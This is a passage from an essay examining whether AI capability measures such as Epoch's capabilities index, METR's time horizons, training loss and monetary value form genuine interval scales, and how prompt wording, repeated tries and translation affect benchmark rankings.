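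People's impressions don't fit the index very well. When Ho and colleagues included older data, they estimated a jump of 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later jump less striking, or that the sparse early data made the estimates unreliable. Either explanation could be right, but if we trust the index over people's impressions when they disagree, we can't also use those impressions as evidence that its steps are equal.

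### Current scores

Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index built from 41 benchmarks. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, changed the fitting method in November 2026 to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The computer now produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit, but the logistic formula is the same. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the zero and the unit. Epoch AI lists these scores among others:

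| Model | Released | Score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the index. If the index is an interval measure, Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 (24 points) than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 points).

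Comparisons between gaps can be much less certain than they appear from the scores. In the table, the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is about five times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Ho and colleagues' original results, it was four times. But the range for GPT-4's score runs from 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet to slightly above it, so the true ratio could be as low as two, or too high to mean much. The ranges are also calculated on the assumption that the logistic formula is right, so they account for noisy and missing scores but not for the possibility that another curve would be better.

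A single score also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher for software engineering (167). Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

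### How the curve sets the intervals

Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark. Under the logistic curve these scores are equally spaced, because their log-odds are 0, 1 and 2. The logistic curve is one example of a link function, a curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Other link functions space the same three scores differently.

| Link function | Formula for the score | Gap from 50% to 73% | Gap from 73% to 88% |
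|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−e^x) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Log-log | exp(−e^(−x)) | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Straight line | x, between 0 and 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison within each row matters. The first upgrade is about 1.3 times as large as the second under the complementary log-log curve and 1.5 times as large on the straight line. Under the log-log curve, the second upgrade is larger.

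The complementary log-log curve suits problems where one good idea is enough. If good ideas occur at random, with an average of λ per problem, the chance of having at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). The curve follows if each additional unit of ability multiplies λ by e (about 2.718). The log-log curve suits tasks that a single mistake ruins. If a model makes mistakes at random, with an average of μ per task, its chance of making none is e^(−μ). The curve follows if each additional unit of ability divides μ by e. A set of research problems might be more like the first case, and a long office workflow more like the second.

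The available scores do not clearly show which curve is best. Ho and colleagues also tried the straight line, cut off at 0 and 1. They repeatedly fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the scores and used it to predict the rest. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation and the logistic curve 86.4%, but the logistic curve did slightly better on another measure of fit. Two curves can therefore predict benchmark scores almost equally well even when their estimates of the relative size of two upgrades differ by half.

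Scores of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem. A logistic curve never quite reaches 100%, and the statistical distribution in the new version of the index can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch records a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that this choice affects the results. Small differences near 100% are large in log-odds, where the distance from 99% to 99.9% is slightly greater than the distance from 50% to 90%.

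Even a perfect fit would leave the question that the chess players raised. Let c be e^C and d be e^D. The formula for the index then becomes

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

which predicts exactly the same scores. For convenience, choose the unit so that c doubles every 10 points on the index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then has a capability of 1, GPT-5 has 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 has about 21. On the index, the step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. On the rewritten scale it is 5.7 times as large, and progress that was linear becomes exponential. No set of benchmark scores, however large, could favour one version over the other. This is Michell's objection to psychological tests in another setting, since the decision to treat C as the quantity that comes in equal steps was made before anyone looked at the data.

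The choice among ordinary link functions matters less for a broad view of progress. Replacing the logistic curve with a straight line for every benchmark would shift individual models a little, but the chart would probably still rise fairly steadily. The models' index scores correlate with their ranks at about 0.97, so a chart of ranks alone looks much the same. This supports the general direction of the trend, but it is hardly evidence for the intervals between scores.

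### Keeping only the order

All of these versions give every benchmark the same shape of curve, apart from a shift and a stretch. Mokken scaling, which the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken introduced in 1971, drops this requirement. It assumes that one ability lies behind the answers, that the answers are independent once ability is accounted for, and that a higher ability never lowers the chance of success on any question. The curves can otherwise have any shape.

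With right-or-wrong questions, these assumptions imply that people with more correct answers tend to have higher ability, so test-takers can be ranked by their totals. The resulting scale is only ordinal, because stretching part of it and redrawing each curve to match would not change any prediction. A stricter version also requires that the curves never cross, so that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. By Epoch's estimates, WeirdML and ARC-AGI would fail this condition.

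The method's ranking relies on totals from the same set of questions, which makes it harder to apply to AI benchmarks. In Ho and colleagues' data, a typical model had been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, and comparing two models tested on different benchmarks would require further assumptions.

Ranks are also a poor measure of speed. If a company releases ten small upgrades rather than one large one, it adds ten places to the ranking instead of one, even if its final model is identical. To measure speed, an analyst therefore has to assume something about the curves.

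There is little reason to expect all benchmarks to share one curve shape, although assuming so is convenient. Scores on chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks would all have to depend on ability in the same way. On Epoch's charts of individual benchmarks, some sets of scores follow an S-shape more closely than others, and the scores are often too sparse to distinguish a logistic curve from a similar one. Random differences in shape would do little harm, but if the shape changed systematically as benchmarks got harder, it could bend the whole trend.

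### The apparent acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues found that such a bend occurred in April 2024, when progress at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation. Epoch AI has put the increase at 90%. It also reports a 40% acceleration, starting in October 2024, in METR's time horizon, which measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take people.

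The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. By Epoch's figures, the frontier has since advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The April date is a little early for this explanation, though fitting two straight lines to a small number of record-setting models can't date a change precisely.

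The benchmarks were changing at the same time. Designers want tests that the best current models can only partly solve, and Epoch looks for benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. In the index, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Without the penalty that pulls the slopes towards a common value, they are closer to twice as steep.

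Steeper benchmarks can make progress look faster. Suppose scores on a new benchmark rise from 27% to 73% in a year, a gain of 2 in log-odds. If the benchmark's slope is 1, capability rose by 2 units, but if the slope is 1.5, it rose by only 1.3. An analyst who assumed a slope of 1 when it was 1.5 would overstate the year's progress by half.

The index estimates each benchmark's slope and corrects for any steepness it detects, so the 1.5-fold difference is not an error in itself. But a rapid rise in scores can come from a steeper benchmark, faster progress, or both. Separating the two depends on having models that were tested on both old and new benchmarks, and on the assumption that the curves all have the same shape. If either is inadequate, the models' estimated ability scores could partly reflect changes in the benchmarks.

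A change in what the index measures would be harder to correct. If reasoning models improved greatly at multi-step problems and modestly at everything else, and new benchmarks consisted mostly of multi-step problems, the index would show a large gain in general capability. The improvement would be real, but narrower than the name of the index suggests. It is reasonable to think that the benchmarks were right to shift because multi-step reasoning matters more as models become more capable, but the scores are not evidence for that view.

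Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the trend on four measures: the index itself, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and one built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted several kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and tested how well each curve predicted the later part. On the first three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. This result held across different ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. On WeirdML, a single straight line with no acceleration predicted best.

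Barry, who joined Epoch to manage the index and had worked on this analysis, described the evidence as "pretty conclusive" in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*. It is stronger evidence than a bend in one chart. However, the three measures that agree are not independent. The mathematics index shares several benchmarks with the main index and uses the same logistic formula. It also combines an older benchmark, MATH Level 5, with newer ones whose slopes are much steeper, so a change in the tests could have affected both indices in the same way.

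WeirdML, the exception, fits both explanations. If joins between old and new tests caused the acceleration, WeirdML should show none, because it is a single benchmark. But Epoch points out that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes any change hard to detect.

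Deliberate training for benchmarks doesn't seem to be the main cause. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with those whose results they don't. Models' estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the published ones. That is less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This test would not detect a general shift towards reasoning problems, though, because both groups of benchmarks dated from 2024 or later.

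Epoch limits its conclusion to roughly what the evidence supports. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can therefore train models intensively. Progress in those fields very probably sped up. It is much less clear that general capability began to rise twice as fast, because that is true only if the index's units stayed the same size while both the models and the tests changed.

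Researchers could investigate further by scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release, since their designers could not have tailored them to that model. If the acceleration disappeared, the change in benchmarks would be the likelier explanation, provided enough results remained to detect an acceleration. If it persisted, that explanation would be much weaker, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the older benchmarks share one curve.

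## Scales in minutes, prediction error and money

Unlike points on Epoch's index, minutes, bits and dollars have a meaning outside the scale that uses them. They also have a true zero, so a score in one of these units seems more likely to have equal steps. But the units describe a task, a text or a sale, and researchers still have to connect them to ability.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

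METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks that take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that METR pays skilled professionals to complete them as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts.

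*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used experts' estimates instead. The gap is worst for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

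Here t is the task's human completion time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is three hours if β is 1 and 71 minutes if β is 0.6.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every task of about that length.

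This is the two-parameter formula again, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty, except that each AI model has its own slope. As a result, a model's horizon can fall when its performance improves, so it isn't dependable even for ranking models. In March, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Giving every model the same fixed slope solves this, since an extra success can then only raise the estimate. The shared-slope version also predicted unseen results best of all the curves METR compared.

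### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

After correcting a fitting error in March 2026, METR put Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719 minutes. The table compares the increase between those two models with earlier progress, using values of three seconds for GPT-2 and four minutes for GPT-4.

| Step | In minutes | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 4 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | 289 | 6.2 |
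| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 426 | 1.3 |

An upgrade that took Anthropic two and a half months was larger than all previous progress in AI combined when measured in minutes, but less than a tenth of the progress since GPT-2 when measured in doublings.

The size of a measurement error also depends on the scale. METR (2026) said in January that whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly matters to the long-run trend. The difference is negligible in minutes, but on a logarithmic scale it is 2.6 doublings, twice the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

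Minutes are a ratio scale of task length, so an eight-hour task is twice as long as a four-hour one, but a model that can do it isn't necessarily twice as able. The frequency of a musical note is also a physical quantity on a ratio scale. Musicians treat octaves as equal steps, and each octave up doubles the frequency, so equal differences in frequency aren't equal steps in pitch. Ability could likewise be linear in minutes, in the logarithm of minutes, or in neither.

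The fitted curve can't determine whether horizons should be measured in minutes or log minutes. If all models share a slope β, a model with horizon h has odds of (h/t)^β of succeeding at a task of length t. Log horizons then work like chess ratings and, if β is 1, horizons in minutes work like Bradley-Terry strengths. As in chess, the two scales predict the same results.

The size of this step is also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even if 293 minutes were exactly right for Opus 4.5, the step could be anything from a tenth of a doubling to nearly four doublings. Errors for the two models are correlated, which somewhat reduces the uncertainty in the comparison. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 431 minutes, only about half a doubling above 293. Nearly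 all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of just five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

By May, METR was warning that this suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

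### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it, and fitted the relationship between difficulty and time without assuming its shape in advance.

The curve was close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures used. So doublings were not equal steps either, at least on METR's suite and with difficulty measured in log-odds.

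Nguyen and Fithian's models also give each AI an ability score in log-odds, with no reference to minutes. Once rescaled, these scores matched the log horizons in METR's published chart almost perfectly, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore shows the log-odds of success on its tasks well, but its labels in minutes are misleading in the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line.

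Estimated time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between them grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Errors in timing people do less damage, provided they affect all tasks alike. If everybody METR timed had been twice as slow, every horizon would double and the number of doublings between models would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors of this kind could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, however, the measured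 times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this had happened.

A straight line is only one possible reading of the logarithmic chart. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss fitted three growth curves to the horizons. Their average dates for reaching a one-month horizon ranged from November 2027 to September 2028, while those for a 125-year horizon ranged more widely, from December 2029 to July 2032.

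### Why harder tasks take people so much longer

There is an argument for preferring doublings that starts from people rather than AI. Human completion time seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to the person doing it:

T = e^(d − a)

where T is the time, d is the task's difficulty and a is the person's ability. A child who has to add up eights might need half a minute for 7 × 8, and an adult who knows the answer needs a second. A doctoral student might solve an exam problem in an hour that would take the same adult months of study. If this is how people's times behave, an AI model that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have an exponentially growing horizon. The exponential curve would then come from the way people slow down, and AI progress itself could be steady.

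Research on response times gives the argument some support. Psychologists have found that the times people take, from quick reactions to untimed tests, are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a normal curve). A common model treats the logarithm of the time as a number for the question minus a number for the person. METR's timings have a similar pattern. METR modelled the time for each attempt as the task's true length multiplied by a lognormal error. The model fit reasonably well, and about 80% of attempts were within a factor of three of the true length. METR's staff were around ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's own code.

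All of this supports comparing completion times by ratios, but it doesn't show that ability is on the logarithmic scale. If D stands for e^d and A for e^a, the formula becomes

T = D / A

and someone who does everything in half the time has twice the ability, though the predicted times are the same. The number for the person may not be ability anyway. Models of response time often keep speed separate from accuracy, because a careful person can be slow and right, and METR's staff were faster partly because they already knew the code.

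The argument does show that a task has no fixed length, because the "two hours" in a two-hour task depends on who METR timed. The argument also exposes a circularity, which a commenter on *how to game the metr plot* noticed. Anyone who assumes that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale of competence shouldn't be too impressed that competence rises in a straight line on that scale.

That leaves people's impressions, which mostly favour the logarithm. Few people would call METR's staff ten times as able as the contractors, or say that Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. These impressions are some evidence, particularly as METR wanted its measure to be intuitive, but they can't determine how large each step on the scale is.

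### Time as the cost of labour

The strongest argument for measuring ability in plain minutes is that employers pay for time. An engineer's eighth hour costs as much as the first, so an eight-hour task costs twice as much as a four-hour one when an engineer does it. If ability means the size of the job that a model can take over, minutes are the right unit.

The value of taking over longer tasks still depends on how much work comes in tasks of that length. Suppose a firm has 100 hours of work a week in tasks of up to five hours and 20 hours in tasks of five to 12 hours. Ignoring failures, raising a model's horizon from zero to five hours lets it do 100 hours of that work, and raising it from five to 12 hours adds only 20 more. The second increase is larger in minutes of horizon but adds only a fifth as much work.

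METR says that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. To convert a horizon into a speed-up, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest by hand. Pay does not always track difficulty either. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price was unrelated to how often a model succeeded at it, and METR's researchers could not explain why.

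METR also cautions that the chart's horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, because models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. It says the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. It adds that the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

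Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. This gap alone is no objection to counting doublings, because if every model's horizon for computer use were one-fiftieth of its horizon for software, any two models would be the same number of doublings apart in both.

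It becomes an objection if the ratio changes over time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from scores on Epoch's index, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If so, a doubling on the chart is less than a doubling in real research. However, Naam compared estimates with the companies' own figures, and neither came from running these models on METR's tasks.

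### Prediction error

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). Their error, called the loss, depends on the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

loss = average of −log₂ p

A model's prediction error on a word is one bit if it gave the word a probability of one half, two bits if it gave a probability of one quarter, and zero if it gave a probability of one. Bits add up from word to word, so they form a ratio scale of prediction error on a given text.

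Loss also behaves more lawfully than any benchmark score. Researchers have found that it falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train a model, roughly as

L = E + k / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text, and k and α are constants. If α were 0.15, halving the distance to the floor would take about 100 times as much computing power.

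Equal reductions in loss do not produce equal gains in useful ability. Suppose a problem has only one acceptable answer, 20 words long. A model with an average loss of L bits per word produces the whole answer with probability 2^(−20L). It succeeds 1.6% of the time at a loss of 0.3 bits per word, 6.3% at 0.2 bits, and 25% at 0.1 bits. The two reductions are the same size, but the second adds about four times as many successes as the first.

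The same fall in loss can also bring different skills. In a 1,000-word text where one word is the answer to a hard problem, a model that raises its probability for that word from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2 reduces its total loss by nine bits, or 0.009 bits per word. Slightly better guesses about where the commas go could reduce it by as much. Later training on practical tasks can also make a model more useful without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

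Psychologists have equally exact measures of people, such as reaction time. Reaction time correlates weakly with general intelligence, but nobody thinks that someone who reacts twice as fast is twice as intelligent. With AI, speed can change without any change in intelligence, because a company can often run a model on more chips to get the same answers faster.

### Money

Measuring AI in money shows what a model is worth rather than how able it is. If a firm would pay at most $1,000 a month extra for one upgrade and another $1,000 for the next, the two upgrades are equally valuable to that firm, even if they improved the model's ability by different amounts. A buyer can also compare unlike gains, such as better translation and better programming, by what each is worth.

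But that value depends on the buyer and on what else is for sale. If two companies compete for a contract that goes entirely to the better proposal, a slight advantage may be worth the whole contract to them but nothing to a student. If a rival gives away an equally good model, the price of the original could quickly collapse even though its ability has not changed.

Adding up value across the economy brings back Georgescu-Roegen's difficulty with price levels. Suppose customers buy only two AI services:

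| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 100 at $10 each | 2,000 at $1 each |
| Computer programs | 10 at $100 each | 20 at $100 each |

Spending doubles, from $2,000 to $4,000. To measure output growth, a statistician has to hold prices fixed. At the first year's prices, output grew from $2,000 to $22,000, or 11 times. At the second year's prices, it grew from $1,100 to $4,000, or 3.6 times. Both calculations are standard. The results differ because translations grew most and also became much cheaper, as often happens when the cost of a given level of AI performance falls quickly.

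Sales also leave out part of the benefit. A customer who would have paid $10 for a $1 translation gains $9 that appears in no company's accounts. To include it, an economist has to estimate what people would have paid, which is much harder to observe than what they did pay.

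## Whether ability stays the same thing across tasks, prompts and test-takers

Even a well-chosen unit doesn't help if the ability being measured changes from one test to the next. Researchers can check parts of Georgescu-Roegen's condition that gains be the same in kind. They can reword a question, repeat it, translate it or give it to a person instead of a model, and see whether the results remain consistent.

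People often confuse three explanations for test results that don't fit the expected pattern. The first is noise, such as when a model misses a question it usually answers correctly. The second is that the test draws on several stable abilities, such as arithmetic and reading. The third is that the test measures a different kind of thing in different cases. For example, 17 × 24 tests calculation for most people but memory for someone who has memorised the answer.

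The Rasch formula helps to separate these explanations. Let θ be a model's ability, b the question's difficulty and s the extra effect of a particular wording or setting on that model:

log-odds of success = θ − b + s

If a new wording makes a question equally harder for every model, only the question's difficulty, b, changes, and the gaps between models stay the same. If the wording instead shifts two models' abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, by different amounts, s₁ and s₂, the gap between them becomes (θ₁ − θ₂) + (s₁ − s₂). Whether the scale is still an interval scale then depends on how s varies.

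| Explanation | How s behaves | Effect on an interval scale |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Varies at random from try to try | Makes scores less certain, but leaves the intervals intact if the noise is similar for all models |
| Several stable abilities | Depends on other abilities, which carry over to new tests | Rules out a single scale unless something fixes how the abilities combine, but each ability can have its own |
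| Change in kind | Follows no pattern that carries over to new settings | Rules out any interval scale that covers those settings |

If ability changes in kind from one setting to another, an analyst can always hide the change by adding a new ability for each setting. To check for this, the analyst can fix the list of abilities and see whether it predicts results in settings that nobody has tried yet.

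### The same question in other words

Small changes to a prompt can have a large effect on a model's score. Prompts often include a few worked examples, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the character that separates them can shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. Changing the separator would not change the model's ability by that much.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) modified the questions in eight standard benchmarks without changing the correct answers, by adding typos, padding prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, and paraphrasing. A single modification changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

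The order counts as changed even if only two nearly equal models swap places, so rank correlations are more informative. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. When prompts included worked examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.95 to 0.96, so these changes hardly affected the order. Without examples, adding quotation marks or blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67, so the order changed considerably.

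Romanou and colleagues also divided the variance in each model's right and wrong answers into a part due to the question and a part due to the wording. Suppose a model gets four out of ten questions right in every wording, two wrong in every wording, and the other four right in half of the wordings. Its success rate is 60%, so the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The last four questions each have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 across wordings and the other six have none, so the average over all ten is 0.10. Wording therefore accounts for 0.10 out of 0.24, or 42% of the variance.

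In the real data, prompt wording accounted for about half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares include random noise, because each prompt ran only once, and they describe single answers rather than whole scores. If the answers that change with wording in the example did so independently of each other, the score on a similar test of 1,000 questions would typically vary by only one percentage point.

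Changes that affect models unequally are a bigger problem for intervals. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 5.7 points under the paraphrases that lowered its score most, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 under its own worst paraphrases. So on GPT-5's worst paraphrases, the gap between the two models must have moved by at least five points. Some of that shift may be chance, because selecting the worst results also selects unlucky ones.

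Part of the trouble comes from how testers mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, wording each question 12 ways. Testers often mark multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, without reading the answer it would give. Marked this way, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the wording. When another AI model read the answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The average rank correlation among four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

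Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. The results on the school questions fit that conclusion better than those on the much harder GPQA Diamond, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of the hard questions, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict in all 12 wordings. This is not very surprising, since a small change in wording is most likely to change the answer when a question is at the edge of a model's ability. AI judges are also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the judge's instructions moved GPT-4o between first and third place.

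Rankings look more stable in a larger experiment by Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six benchmarks. Scores fell significantly, but the order of the models changed relatively little. The models' original averages ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%, so their order was hard to change. The leading models on a public ranking are usually much closer together.

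Most of this evidence points to noise and poor marking, and testers can deal with both. *The Wording Effect* (2026) recommends reporting a range around the score to show how much it depends on phrasing. The remaining differences between models may come from a separate ability to cope with messy text. Romanou and colleagues treat robustness as "a distinct axis of model behavior", which would make it one of several stable abilities. None of these experiments shows that rewording a question makes it test a different kind of ability.

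### Repeated tries and close variants

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from noise only by asking each version of a question more than once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

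The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries. The same five models averaged 86%.

Some drop was inevitable, since 16 answers give a model 16 chances to make a mistake. The size of the drop is evidence about the kind of failure. We can use the five models' other published scores to estimate what they would have averaged under different explanations.

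| If failures were | Expected average |
|---|---|
| Random slips, equally likely on every try | 60% |
| Tied to particular questions, with no link between variants | 83% |
| Tied to particular skills, so that all four variants fail together | 96% |

The actual figure of 86% is closest to the middle row, so these models tended to fail on particular questions. This is clearest for the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so its answers varied on very few questions. Noise matters more for other models. On average across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the rest from questions with mixed results.

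Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, but different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed on one variant, giving 78 wrong answers between them, while the other three questions received only 11. A variant that is hard for nearly every model has a higher difficulty, b, which doesn't affect the gaps between models. So the weak prediction doesn't show that rearranging the objects in a picture made the question test something else.

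The agreement was only partial, however. In families where at least three models failed, the question with the most failures accounted for an average of 61% of the family's failures, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed on a question at random. Some failures may therefore be due to effects specific to each model.

The results also give good evidence that there are several abilities rather than one. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer raised its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. When a change greatly improves one kind of performance and barely affects another, that is a strong reason to score the two separately.

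Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. The results therefore don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, and the selection probably favoured questions with unusual traps. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the questions were not chosen because those particular models failed them.

People are inconsistent too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) retested people on reasoning problems they had got wrong and found that their second answers were only moderately consistent with their first.

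### The same question in another language

Translating a question changes its setting more than paraphrasing it does. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 fairly small models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 general knowledge questions in seven, and estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language.

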